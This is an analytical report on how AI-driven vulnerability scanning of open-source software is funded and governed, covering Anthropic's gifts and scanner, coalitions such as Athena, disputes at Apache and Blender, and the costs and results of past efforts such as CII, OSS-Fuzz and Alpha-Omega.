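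Chainguard's Athena began when two banks, BNY and JPMorganChase, used restricted AI models and found more flaws than they could fix. Members pool the flaws they find, and Chainguard patches them privately. According to Infosecurity Magazine, members can install the repaired versions before the flaws become public, and the coalition also coordinates disclosure to the original projects. Chainguard reported in early July that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, but did not say how many it had fixed. A third group, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA), serves the financial industry.

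These schemes raise money because they are only partly public goods. A bank that pays gets fixes sooner, or gets fixes for old versions that nobody else will repair, so it can't get the same benefit by waiting for others to pay. The drawback is that a hospital outside the scheme may run the vulnerable version for longer than a member bank does. IBM has eased this problem by offering one of its two Lightwell services free to 185 universities and 100 non-profits. Farimani, who heads the Akrites member RapidFort, warned at the launch against fragmenting open source "behind proprietary walls", although his company also sells hardened software.

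### Conditions on public money

Governments can attach conditions to their funding that have nothing to do with security. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew from a US National Science Foundation grant worth $1.5 million over two years. The foundation said the terms required it to declare that it ran no programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion in breach of federal anti-discrimination law. The condition covered everything the foundation did, and the government could have taken back money it had already paid. The grant would have paid for tools to check every new package on PyPI as programmers uploaded it. Such checks might have caught the infected LiteLLM release sooner.

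Three months later Anthropic gave the foundation the same amount over the same period. Willison, who refers to the withdrawal as "our decision", called the gift "outstanding news". A lab had stepped in quickly after a government set terms the foundation couldn't accept. But the incident counts against one government's terms more than against public funding in general, since Germany was paying for work on PHP during the same period. Companies set conditions too. Usage credits, for example, can be spent only on the company's own services.

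Public funding can also fail suddenly. In 2025 the US government nearly ended its support for the CVE catalogue, and IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* describes a last-minute reprieve. Gold Eagle depends on an information-sharing law that was due to expire in September 2026, and an official said at the launch that without renewal it would be "fundamentally challenged". Maintainers would be safest with several kinds of funder that are unlikely to run into trouble at the same time.

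It is less clear that governments are slow. Gold Eagle took six weeks to set up because it needed no new money, while the open-source bill has waited four years for Congress. Governments can open a clearinghouse quickly with borrowed staff, but they need a budget to pay maintainers.

### Who controls the strongest models

Taxes and user fees can pay a maintainer's wages, but they can't produce a model as good as the labs' best. Anthropic decides case by case which projects may use OSS Scanner, and the service is good enough that exclusion matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version: 85 were new and ready to report, 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was wrong. The figures are Anthropic's own, but OpenSSL's Anton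 Arapov also found the scanner's reports as good as the ones people send, and sometimes better.

However, control over a model doesn't determine who pays for its use. Gold Eagle's officials planned to use closed models such as Mythos, and a government can offer labs something other than money. IFP suggested offering them faster approval for data centres in return for early access. Pesoli and colleagues point out that defenders who rely on a few closed models also depend on their makers' private decisions about who gets access. Pesoli and colleagues would use open-weight models for easier jobs, such as first-pass filtering and drafting patches, and save the strongest models for work that justifies the price. This would reduce that dependence but not end it.

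Anthropic built OSS Scanner for teams that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws and have time to investigate more. Other projects would need someone to pay for more people before a free scan could help them much.

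## The case for restraint by labs

Some people who want safer open-source software would still like labs to do less of the work, or to do it on different terms. They accept that the software has flaws, but they object that labs use public projects as test beds and showcases, tie them to one company's models, steer them towards donors' interests and benefit from their reputations.

### Scanning for show

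Open-source code is attractive for testing models. A lab can read it without permission, outsiders can confirm what the model found, and finding a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD impresses customers more than a benchmark score. The Atlantic Council wanted labs' support but warned them against turning open-source projects into "de facto testbeds". It wanted discoveries to make the code safer, not to become "leverage to win enterprise contracts".

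A fix to OpenBSD protects its users equally well whatever Anthropic hoped to gain by looking for the bug. But a lab that mainly wants publicity gets it when it announces a bug, while users benefit only after someone writes a patch and they install it. Such a lab would search many famous projects, announce large numbers of bugs and lose interest in the repairs.

Anthropic's early results partly fit that description. By June it had scanned more than 1,000 projects and counted 23,019 possible flaws. It estimated that 6,202 were of high or critical severity, and projects had patched 97. A lab that found flaws faster than anyone could fix them would produce the same numbers. Anthropic later promised to agree on a rate of reports with maintainers, and because that promise brings little publicity, it favours this more charitable explanation.

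### What the Atlantic Council asked for

The Council proposed two principles, transparency and restraint. For transparency, it wanted the labs to publish data from their experiments on open-source projects. Anthropic had a public dashboard, but two months after announcing Mythos it had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries. This was less secretive than it sounds, because most of the flaws had no patch and the usual 90-day disclosure period had not yet ended.

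The Council therefore focused on figures that labs could combine and publish without naming any project. These include the types of flaw, how different kinds of projects and programming languages compare, the cost of each discovery, and how often labs and maintainers are in touch. A funder could use them to decide whether to spend the next $100,000 on scanning or wages. Figures on scans that found nothing would also help, because if a lab publishes only its successes, others can't tell which code is already solid.

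Restraint would change what labs do before they report flaws. The Council wanted outside security companies to verify findings first, and labs to prioritise flaws that attackers are already using. OpenAI's Patch the Planet comes close to the first proposal because engineers from Trail of Bits check the findings, though OpenAI pays the firm. In August the non-profit OWASP, which publishes widely used guidance on web security, launched a similar programme for fixes called OASIS. AI drafts the patches, and security professionals and AI agents review them before anyone sends them to a project (Open Source For You's *OWASP Launches OASIS To Fix Open Source Bugs At Scale* (2026)).

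The obvious objection to restraint is that if a lab stops scanning when maintainers fall behind, attackers can still find the remaining flaws. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it, so scanning ahead of the repairs helps only if someone sorts the results. Suppose maintainers can fix 100 flaws this month. If a lab has found 1,000, they can fix the worst 100, but only after somebody ranks all 1,000, and there are already too few people to do that.

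A reasonable limit is for a lab to scan code no faster than it can review the findings. Anthropic was well past that limit in October, with most of its findings still unreviewed. OSS Scanner shifts the review to projects that have volunteered to do it, which addresses the objection about consent but does not provide the outside checking the Council requested.

### Credits and one company's models

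Edward J. Yoon, a member of the Apache Software Foundation, points out in *On AI Funding and Open Source Sustainability* that paying in credits ties the work "to specific platforms". He adds that the topics tend to match what the sponsor wants to know about its own models, such as how well they find and patch flaws, and that the results then improve those models. Yoon doesn't consider any of this "inherently problematic", but he asks how much of the value reaches the people who do the extra work.

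Dependence builds up gradually as a project writes its scanning scripts around one model and its maintainers learn which mistakes that model tends to make. Suppose the scans use $3,000 of credits a month. A six-month gift is worth $18,000 at list prices, but continuing the scans would cost $36,000 a year, about half the average pay of a PHP Foundation contractor in 2025. When the gift ends, the project must find the money, rebuild its tools around another model or stop scanning.

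This complaint applies much more to continuing services than to repairs. A patch stays in the code whichever model wrote it, and a project that can switch to an open-weight model loses only some quality. The complaint applies most strongly to restricted models, because a project cannot buy a replacement. Anthropic's customers had this problem in June, when the government made the company take Mythos offline.

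### The dispute at Apache

These objections all applied in April, when Anthropic gave $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In the minutes of the May board meeting, officers called the gift the largest single cash contribution the foundation had ever received (Apache Software Foundation, 2026). It equals 44% of the $3.4 million that the board had just budgeted for the year.

Much of the argument among members seems to have happened in private. The fullest account comes from a supporter of the gift, Rusackas, whose *Project Glasswing and the ASF* reported "real gratitude" but also "genuine unease" among members and in the wider open-source world. He named none of the critics, so his summary is the closest account of their side.

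He reported that critics worried Anthropic would use the Apache brand as "a credibility signal for a commercial initiative". They also asked what it meant for a neutral foundation when "a single donor with its own agenda contributes at this scale". Others expected unpaid maintainers to be left with thousands of findings they hadn't asked for. Still others asked who else could use a model that finds unknown flaws, since the same ability would help attackers.

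Rusackas called the concerns real but opposed keeping AI companies at a distance. He argued that the technology exists whether or not Apache takes part, so the question is "how, and on whose terms". He saw the gift as an admission that companies which profit from open source should help pay for it. He wanted projects to set their own rules for AI-assisted reports and to ask for help with repairs as part of the bargain.

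Rusackas has a stake in the answer because he was one of the proposed founding members of Apache Magpie, a project to build AI tools for maintainers. He may also have conceded more to the critics than he intended when he wrote that Glasswing shows the industry "knows it needs open source to legitimize what it's building". The critics' complaint is similar, but Rusackas thinks open-source projects can use the industry's need to bargain.

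Anthropic's publicity work lends the complaint some support. According to the May minutes, the foundation's marketing team coordinated with Anthropic's PR team on a press release "touting" the donation. This is ordinary practice for a charity, and the Apache Software Foundation's *How Sponsors Help ASF Steward Open Source for the Public Good* explains that sponsors routinely get promotion and "brand recognition". FOSS Force's *Does Acting Like Good Guys Actually Make Anthropic Good Guys?* (2026) asked whether Anthropic was paying back open source or "buying goodwill", though the company could easily be doing both.

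Blender, a free 3D graphics program, had a similar dispute at about the same time. Its managers had announced Anthropic as a Corporate Patron, a member of Blender's development fund. After complaints from the community, they apologised for not consulting contributors first and took the money as a single donation without the membership (Blender). Readers were discussing the change by 1 May beneath GamingOnLinux's *Blender change the Anthropic AI funding deal* (2026), and one thought the managers had started from the view that "Money's money". The change suggests that for many of the critics, Anthropic's status as a patron was a large part of the problem.

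### How Apache governs the money

In its launch announcement, published before Rusackas's account, the Apache Software Foundation contrasted its projects, governed by "diverse, global communities", with vendor-controlled platforms. It invited other AI companies to contribute on the same "vendor-neutral" terms.

The Apache Software Foundation's 1,188 individual members elect its nine-person board, according to its *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026), and a company can't buy a seat. Anthropic therefore has no formal vote on anything Apache does. At the Linux Foundation, by contrast, a company with the highest level of membership may appoint a director, according to FOSS Force.

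A donor without a vote can still influence what an organisation works on. FOSS Force complained in *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* (2026) that the gift had "quietly" become seed money for the Responsible AI Initiative, a day after the foundation announced it as general support. The records suggest hurried planning more than a late change of mind. At the 15 April board meeting, the foundation's president congratulated colleagues on arranging the initiative and its donations "very quickly", and the treasurer already described the money as a contribution to the initiative (Apache Software Foundation, 2026). Nothing public shows whether Anthropic or Apache suggested the focus on AI.

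It is also hard to tell what the money paid for. The treasurer explained in April that the foundation doesn't usually track spending from a gift unless the donor gave it for a stated purpose. In May he asked again whether to set up separate accounts. These would let members see where the money went, but would also commit the foundation to spending all of it on AI. Without them, the gift works much like unrestricted cash, and the AI label may change little in practice.

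The board took more care over who would run the initiative. In June it considered creating a vice president and a 16-person committee to provide projects with "access to AI models and tooling", but put the plan aside (Apache Software Foundation's *Create the Responsible AI Executive Committee* (2026)). In July it unanimously approved a single officer to set and coordinate policies for using AI within the foundation, and appointed Jeff Genender, whom the June plan had also named (Apache Software Foundation's *Establish the Office of Vice President, Responsible AI* (2026)). The role had changed from distributing a sponsor's products to making rules about them.

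Over three days in August, the Apache Software Foundation's security and tooling teams ran Claude Mythos 5 on 230 of its repositories. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports that projects prepared beforehand and received the findings through the usual disclosure process. Apache chose the code and controlled the reports, which answers much of the test-bed complaint. The complaint about dependence remains, because every scan used a model from the initiative's largest donor.

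Apache has long avoided anything that looks like "paying for development", so that no sponsor can buy control of a project's direction. In May the Apache Logging project, which maintains the Java library behind the 2021 Log4Shell emergency, asked to use sponsors' money to pay project members for security triage, releases and documentation. The fundraising officer referred the request to the board and warned about the tax rules that stop charities from benefiting insiders. Apache can hire contractors for its central security team, and did so in March. But if the board holds to the old rule, a lab could give Apache millions and none of it would pay a project's maintainers to check security reports.

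### Code that a project will not accept

A project may not want a lab's patches. In June 2025, QEMU, an open-source program that runs virtual machines and underlies many cloud services, adopted one of the strictest policies on AI-generated code, under which maintainers were to "DECLINE any contributions which are believed to include or derive from AI generated content". Contributors could still use AI to research a problem or hunt for bugs, provided none of the output ended up in the patch. Under that wording, a lab could report a flaw in QEMU but would need a person to write the fix.

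The Linux kernel project allows AI-written code but requires a person to take responsibility for it. Under its rules, "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags". With that tag, a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The person who submits a patch must review all the AI-generated code, sign for it and name the model in a separate "Assisted-by" tag. A lab therefore can't have an automated system submit patches to Linux without a person signing for them.

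Apache's guidelines are closer to Linux's, emphasizing human oversight, licensing and documentation. Projects revise these rules as the tools change, so a lab has to check them before each batch of patches.

Two legal risks lie behind such rules. A model may reproduce code from its training data that came with an incompatible licence, and the person who signs off on the patch may have no way of knowing. A project may also be unable to enforce its licence on code that a model wrote alone, because a US appeals court held in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. Both risks are small for a typical security fix. Adding a missing length check takes a line or two, and most programmers would write it in much the same way. The risks are greater for the ambitious rewrites that Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund is meant to encourage.

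Trust is a more serious obstacle, and the XZ Utils backdoor shows why. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. From 2021 an account called Jia Tan sent him useful patches. Other accounts, probably working with it, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions with a hidden way into certain Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March while investigating why logins were taking about half a second too long. By then, most of the Linux distributions that had included these versions had done so only in test releases.

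Unlike Jia Tan, a lab has a public name, identifiable staff and a great deal to lose. But its offer can look the same to an exhausted volunteer, who sees a capable stranger with good patches and an urgent reason to merge them. An attacker could pretend to be from a lab or, as the TanStack attack at OpenAI showed, use a real employee's stolen credentials. A disclosure deadline adds pressure to accept whatever patch comes with the report. A long run of good patches also makes reviewers less careful, which Jia Tan relied on.

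Open-source licences do not require maintainers to accept any of this help. A maintainer may turn down a correct patch because it is hard to read or because they would rather write their own, and a company that disagrees can apply the patch to its own copy of the software. Projects can also cut off a source of reports, as Apache did in April when it left Huntr, an outside bug bounty programme.

Maintainers can refuse a lab's patches, but they can't stop a lab from reading public code, finding flaws in it and publishing them once a deadline passes. The lab decides whether to hold back, so the Council addressed its request for restraint to labs rather than projects.

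### Terms that answer the objections

Most of the complaints concern the form of the help, so labs can meet many of them without giving less.

| Safeguard | Complaint it answers | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Grants through a neutral body | A donor picks the projects and tasks that suit it | The neutral body lends its own good name, and small projects may miss out |
| Cash without conditions | Credits tie a project to one company's models | The donor still gets the publicity |
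| Work by invitation | Labs use projects as test beds and send reports nobody asked for | Projects too stretched to ask get nothing |
| Several donors | One company has too much influence | Donors from the same industry may share the same interests |
| A single gift without membership | The company gains lasting status from the project's name | The project can't count on the money next year |
| Outside checking and published data | Labs announce impressive totals that nobody can assess | Someone has to pay the checkers |

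Giving through a neutral body works best when the body decides how to spend the money after it arrives. Alpha-Omega makes its own grants, although its backers have some say. Even so, money tends to go to projects that have an organisation to receive it, which doesn't help lone maintainers. Rudra (2026), in *Anthropic Just Handed Apache $1.5M*, welcomed the gift but complained that large donations go to established foundations while small projects that matter just as much struggle.

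Auditing projects only by invitation protects maintainers' time. Apache asks projects that want an audit to document their security model and be "ready to process any findings" before they apply, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Security Resources*. A lab that audited only projects that had prepared in this way would not overwhelm those willing to take part, but it would miss abandoned code that is still widely used, some of which probably needs the most attention. For that code, a lab could scan without an invitation and submit a fix with its report, or pay someone to maintain the project first.

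Apache's initiative still depends mainly on Anthropic, which supplied 86% of its first money and helps to fund Alpha-Omega, the source of the rest. If the foundation raised the remainder of its $10 million target from others, Anthropic's share would fall to 15%. Apache could then continue the programme without Anthropic's support, which would do more for its independence than any statement about neutrality.

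A lab could answer the good-name complaint by giving anonymously, as a donor to Apache did this spring at the lowest sponsorship level. But if a $1.5 million gift were anonymous, the foundation's members couldn't judge whether the donor was influencing it, which is what critics of the April gift most wanted to know. A named donor would avoid most of the advertising, without hiding the money, by giving cash, asking for no sponsor benefits and leaving the announcement to the recipient.

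## What earlier funding achieved and what full hardening would cost

A lab could accept all of those terms and still waste its money if paying for work on shared software doesn't make the software safer. Companies began paying for this work in earnest in 2014, after a flaw in OpenSSL alarmed them, so some of their programmes are old enough to judge.

### Heartbleed and the Core Infrastructure Initiative

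OpenSSL has a "heartbeat" function that lets two computers check that a connection is still alive. One sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. In versions released from March 2012, the code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was stored next to that byte in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or the site's private key. The flaw became public in April 2014 under the name Heartbleed.

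OpenSSL had one full-time employee when Heartbleed was disclosed. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that handled its money, wanted half a dozen, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. SDxCentral (2014) reports that OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, and that it received about $9,000 in the week of the disclosure.

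Within weeks the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII), to which 19 companies pledged almost $4 million (OpenForum Europe, *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed?*). It started with OpenSSL, the remote-login program OpenSSH and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step. It paid two existing OpenSSL maintainers, Steve Henson and Andy Polyakov, to work full-time. It also brought the OpenSSL team together for its first meeting in 15 years (Linux Foundation, *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*).

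James Walden's *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) compares OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed. By the end of 2016, developers were making three times as many changes a month as before Heartbleed, the code had become much less complex, and the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The study can't separate the effect of CII's money from that of the publicity, which brought in other help. For instance, Nokia's networks business made what was then the largest single contribution in OpenSSL's history without joining CII.

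CII also paid for an audit of OpenSSL's code. eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* reports that CII didn't disclose what it spent on each project. The audit's findings seem to have had little publicity, so it is hard to credit particular fixes to it. Alpha-Omega paid for another OpenSSL audit in 2023 (Alpha-Omega (2024)). In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12 more vulnerabilities in one release. AI found all of them, according to the title of a post by Stanislav Fort, whose company did the work, in LessWrong's *Secure Program Synthesis*. Some of those flaws were older than Heartbleed, so the audits had missed them.

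CII's funding for OpenSSL ended after three years. OpenSSL (2023) described the support as critical but always a short-term measure. The project then tried selling contracts for particular features, but these never provided a reliable income, and sponsorship still varied from year to year. Even so, CII achieved a good result for a few million dollars. It rescued a nearly moribund project by paying two people who already knew the code, although the project had no lasting budget and its software still had flaws.

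### OSS-Fuzz

A fuzzer could have caught Heartbleed before release. Researchers later showed that a fuzzer finds the flaw quickly if someone writes a small program, called a fuzz target, that passes the fuzzer's test inputs to the right part of OpenSSL. In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which runs fuzzers continuously on open-source projects using Google's computers. It reports crashes privately to the maintainers and retests the code after they change it.

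As of May 2025, Google credited OSS-Fuzz with helping to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Google has never published the full cost. The $600,000 that niplav mentions covers only rewards to people who connected projects to the service, and the computing must have cost far more.

OSS-Fuzz tests only the code that its fuzz targets reach. GStreamer, an open-source media library, had been in the programme for about seven years when a GitHub researcher reported 29 new vulnerabilities in it in 2024. The fuzz targets reached only about a fifth of GStreamer's code. Google has used AI to write more targets, and in 2024 one of them exposed an OpenSSL flaw that had probably been there for two decades.

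Fuzzers also work best on errors that make a program crash or misuse memory. A program that lets the wrong person log in doesn't crash, so a fuzzer can't detect the error unless someone has written down what should happen.

OSS-Fuzz has probably been the most productive of the earlier programmes, because it keeps testing new code as developers add it, while an audit covers only the code that exists at the time. Its success depended on one rich company paying for the computing for ten years, so a lab that wants to copy it should plan for a similar commitment.

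### Log4Shell

Log4j is a Java library, maintained by Apache volunteers, that programs use to record events in a log. If a recorded message contained a specially written address, Log4j could fetch code from that address and run it. This flaw, called Log4Shell, became public in December 2021. An attacker only had to get a program to log the message, for instance by typing it in as a username. Ordinary fuzzing, which looks for crashes, would have been little use because Log4j didn't crash; it looked up addresses in messages, as its developers had intended.

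The volunteers released an incomplete fix within days of the disclosure and needed three more releases before the end of the month. The White House met with software companies in January 2022. That May, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF published a plan to spend about $150 million over two years on ten kinds of security work, and a few companies pledged $30 million towards it.

The Log4j response is the clearest case of companies promising more during an emergency than they later paid. There seems to be no public account of the other $120 million arriving. OpenSSF's budget for its own technical projects stayed small. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records $100,000 for five proposals in 2024 and $663,248 for 14 in 2025. Log4j itself got about €600,000 from Germany's public fund in 2023, but last May its maintainers were again asking Apache for money for security triage. Nobody seems to have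 measured whether the response made Log4j or the libraries around it safer.

### Alpha-Omega

Alpha-Omega began in February 2022 with $5 million from Google and Microsoft (Alpha-Omega's *Reports*). Its "Alpha" half pays for close work with the most important projects, and its "Omega" half uses automation to try to find and fix flaws in thousands of others. By March 2026 it had made more than 70 grants totaling more than $20 million. In 2025 it put $5.8 million into 14 projects, according to OpenSSF (2026). The 2024 figure is less certain because Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives nearly $4.5 million, while a page on OpenSSF's website gives nearly $6 million.

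Alpha-Omega's staff write that the most durable gains come from hiring the right person to work on security. The JavaScript runtime Node.js had no security working group in 2021. With a full-time engineer on a grant, it now releases security fixes twice as often, according to Matteo Collina, a member of its technical committee. In the Rust project, three part-time volunteers could only react to problems until the grants paid for two full-time engineers. Python's paid security developer, Seth Larson, wrote guides that the Linux kernel's developers used when they began assigning their own CVE numbers.

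Omega did much worse. Its goal for 2024 was to free the 10,000 most important open-source projects of critical vulnerabilities. It scanned more than 9,000 projects and reported just over 70 bugs and vulnerabilities. It also hoped to spread better security practices. The staff admitted that "we did not get this done", because maintainers of small projects were reluctant to take on more work, and concluded that "adding money isn't a quick fix".

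They also concluded that open-source projects were "remarkably secure", which the past year has made hard to believe. By June, Anthropic's scans had flagged more than 20 possible flaws per project. Even if only one in five is real, that is more than four per project, compared with fewer than one per hundred projects in Omega's scans. The scanners of 2024 missed most of the flaws, since the software can't have become hundreds of times worse in two years.

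Omega's staff made more progress when they stopped trying to cover everything. They asked the maintainers of Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data processing, to contact the people behind the 719 packages it depends on. The Airflow team picked 16 to work on directly with their maintainers, and some of those packages improved soon afterwards. This approach is slow, but a maintainer is more likely to answer a colleague whose software depends on theirs than a stranger's automated report.

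Audits are the easiest kind of grant to price. A $137,500 grant to the FreeBSD Foundation paid for two audits, one of FreeBSD's code and one of its development process. The security firm Synacktiv found flaws that let an attacker break out of a virtual machine and attack the computer running it, and FreeBSD's security team fixed them. The code audit covered only two components, and this year OpenAI and Calif found further serious flaws in FreeBSD.

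The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges audits for many funders, has better figures. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists $2.8 million of work, 24 published audits and 231 findings. Projects fixed all 16 critical and high-severity findings, all 34 of medium severity, and 80% of the other 181. That is about $117,000 per published audit, $12,000 per finding and $56,000 per finding of at least medium severity. The true costs were probably lower, because some of the money must have gone to audits that OSTIF hadn't yet published.

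| Programme | Money | Work | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative, from 2014 | Almost $4 million in first pledges | Two OpenSSL developers for three years, an audit, help for other projects | Three times as many changes to OpenSSL a month and 91 vulnerabilities fixed by the end of 2016, from all causes |
| OSS-Fuzz, from 2016 | Google's computing, undisclosed | Continuous testing of 1,000 projects | More than 13,000 vulnerabilities found and fixed by May 2025 |
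| Response to Log4Shell, from 2022 | $30 million pledged towards a $150 million plan | Ten planned kinds of security work | None published |
| Alpha-Omega, from 2022 | More than $20 million | Security staff, audits, mass scanning | Separate results for each grant, with no common measure |
| OSTIF, 2025 only | $2.8 million | 24 published audits | All 50 findings of medium severity or above fixed |

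### Whether funded projects are safer

No study seems to compare the security of funded projects with that of similar unfunded ones. Walden's study of OpenSSL comes closest, but it covers one project and has no comparison group. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software*, which OSTIF's report recommends, mainly describes which projects two funders chose. Most of what is known comes from funders or their grantees.

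Even a simple comparison of funded and unfunded organisations could mislead, because funders don't choose at random. Alpha-Omega looks for "shovel readiness", meaning organisations that can already hire and manage security staff, and these would probably improve faster than others even without a grant. A funder could avoid this bias by holding a lottery among applicants it rates about equally, then running the same new model on the winners' and losers' code a year later. Alpha-Omega, which has money from seven companies, could do this at almost no extra cost.

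Funders mostly count fixed flaws, but the count may rise only because someone has started looking. Reports of vulnerabilities in OpenSSL rose sharply after Heartbleed because more people were reading the code, and nobody thinks OpenSSL was safer before. Walden concluded that the number of known vulnerabilities isn't a useful indicator of a project's security.

Safety depends on how many flaws remain, and two independent searches can provide a rough estimate of that number. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a library, another finds 50, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a quarter of all the flaws, which implies a total of about 200. The teams found 80 between them, which leaves about 120. But if both teams use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the larger overlap will make the estimate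 too low.

Flaws also differ widely in importance. Almost four-fifths of OSTIF's findings were low-severity or informational. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count showing that attackers had exploited only about 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of that year. They also object to treating a flaw's age as a sign of its importance, as publicity about 27-year-old bugs tends to do. An old flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach, and an intelligence agency may have known about a dangerous one for years.

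Attackers can also break in without exploiting software flaws. The telecoms company Verizon, whose annual survey Pesoli and colleagues use, found in its 2025 report that 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability and 22% with abused login details. Perfect code would therefore not prevent most breaches, though a single flaw in shared software can expose far more systems at once than a stolen password can.

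Two kinds of evidence would be more informative than a count of flaws found. The first is how much attackers pay for a way in. In 2024 a broker was offering $5 million to $7 million for a working way into an iPhone, and prices had multiplied as phone and browser makers improved their defences. No comparable public record seems to exist for web servers. The second is whether a whole type of mistake has disappeared. Alpha-Omega's grants helped Linux's developers turn on compiler checks that reject certain dangerous patterns in memory handling, and those checks also apply to future code. A fund that wanted lasting results would spend more on work like this, although it produces a less impressive list of discoveries.

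### niplav's estimate

niplav's post on patching open-source software, which dates from early 2025, is still the best-known attempt to price the whole job. It puts the cost of fixing most vulnerabilities in open-source software at about $1.9 billion, with a 90% interval from about $31 million to $168 billion. For comparison, niplav notes that an EU programme called Next Generation Internet had spent about €337 million on open-source software since 2018.

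This Fermi estimate multiplies rough guesses. niplav had an AI write the calculation in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers, and then adjusted the values. The post itself lists only Google's prices for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and niplav expected a model good enough for the work to cost more. The other values are in the linked calculation. niplav hasn't publicly justified them beyond offering in the comments to explain them to anyone who asked.

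The interval is so wide because the estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers, including the amount of code, the number of times a model must read it, the tokens used per reading and the price per token. Suppose each of these four could be ten times higher or lower than the best guess. If the errors are independent, they will probably partly cancel, leaving the total uncertain by a factor of about 100 either way (10 to the power of the square root of 4). niplav's interval runs from 1/61 of the median to 88 times the median, which is what three or four such inputs would produce.

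The same arithmetic explains why the average is about $140 billion, 74 times the median. Most of that average comes from a small chance that the bill runs into the trillions, which no funder would pay. One of niplav's commenters pointed out that the work is easy to scale up or down and can start with the most important software, so a funder could stop once the next fix cost more than it was worth. The median is a better guide to what a funder might spend.

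niplav thought that the figure was too low, because it omitted setting up the project, human supervisors and reviewers, testing, and flaws that arise only when different programs interact. The newsletter *March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* put the tokens alone at about $1 billion and called that "a firm lower bound". Its writer compared the total with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a security company's faulty update cost large companies about $5 billion. On that scale, $1.9 billion would be money well spent if it prevented two-fifths of one such disaster, though the writer conceded that patching open-source code might not have prevented that one.

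The estimate also treats hardening as a single job, but developers keep writing new code, and each stronger model finds flaws the last one missed. If each pass cost half as much as the one before, the total would approach twice the cost of the first. If later passes didn't get cheaper, hardening would be a permanent annual expense. Mathematically proving the code correct would reduce the need for repeated searches, but niplav recalled proofs more than ten times as long as the software they covered.

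### Model prices since then

The models that now do this work cost far more per token than the one in niplav's post. By summer Anthropic's strongest models cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to *Mythos found the bugs. Who pays for the fixes?*. Those prices are two-fifths of Glasswing's rates, but 67 times the price in niplav's post for reading and 83 times for writing.

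Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a search, however. *Finding Security Bugs in OSS with LLMs on a Budget* describes a method that runs a model five times for each file in a program, with that file as the starting point. The Linux kernel has more than 80,000 files, so one search takes 400,000 runs. At the ten cents a run that the article assumes, that costs $40,000. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD with Mythos Preview cost just under $20,000 for a thousand runs, or up to $20 each. At $20 a run, the same search of Linux would cost $8 million. Two reasonable assumptions about the cost of a run thus give estimates for the same program that differ by a factor of 200.

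Much of the cost of using an AI model comes from the text it reads. Endor Labs' *Two new models tested, two key takeaways* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read 53 tokens from its stored context for each one it wrote, because it reread its earlier work at every step. The test cost $672, about 40% less than with Claude Opus 5, and Fable scored higher. The cost of a given result is therefore falling, even though the best models' tokens are expensive.

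Cheaper models may reduce the cost further, though probably by less than some people hope. Bruce Schneier pointed out on his blog, Schneier on Security, that the security firm Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published Mythos findings with smaller models. But *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that Aisle had told the models which code to examine and what kind of bug to look for. In a program with 80,000 files, finding the right place to look is most of the work. Pesoli and colleagues make the same point about any test of whether a model can rediscover a known flaw.

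### What a confirmed fix costs

Pesoli and colleagues estimate that a $20,000 search that finds several dozen flaws costs at most $417 to $833 per reported finding, taking "several dozen" as 24 to 48. That excludes the cost of checking each finding and writing the fix, so they also worked through the Firefox search, in which Mozilla accepted only one report in five. The first two rows below are their illustrative figures. The last two assume, as before, four hours to prepare each patch and two for a maintainer to review and release it, at the same $100 to $250 an hour.

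| Cost per accepted flaw | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Searching, if the whole search cost $5,000 to $20,000 | $227 | $909 |
| Checking every report, at half an hour to two hours each | $255 | $2,545 |
| Preparing a patch and tests | $400 | $1,000 |
| Maintainer's review and release | $200 | $500 |
| Total | $1,082 | $4,954 |

People's time makes up about four-fifths of the total at both the low and high ends of the estimate. Better models would most reduce the cost of checking reports (the second row). If 85 of every 97 reports were new and real, as in Anthropic's early test of OSS Scanner, checking would cost between $57 and $571 per flaw. The patch and the review would cost about as much as before. Endor Labs found that accepting an AI's patch because it passes the project's tests amounts to "flipping a coin", so a person still has to read it.

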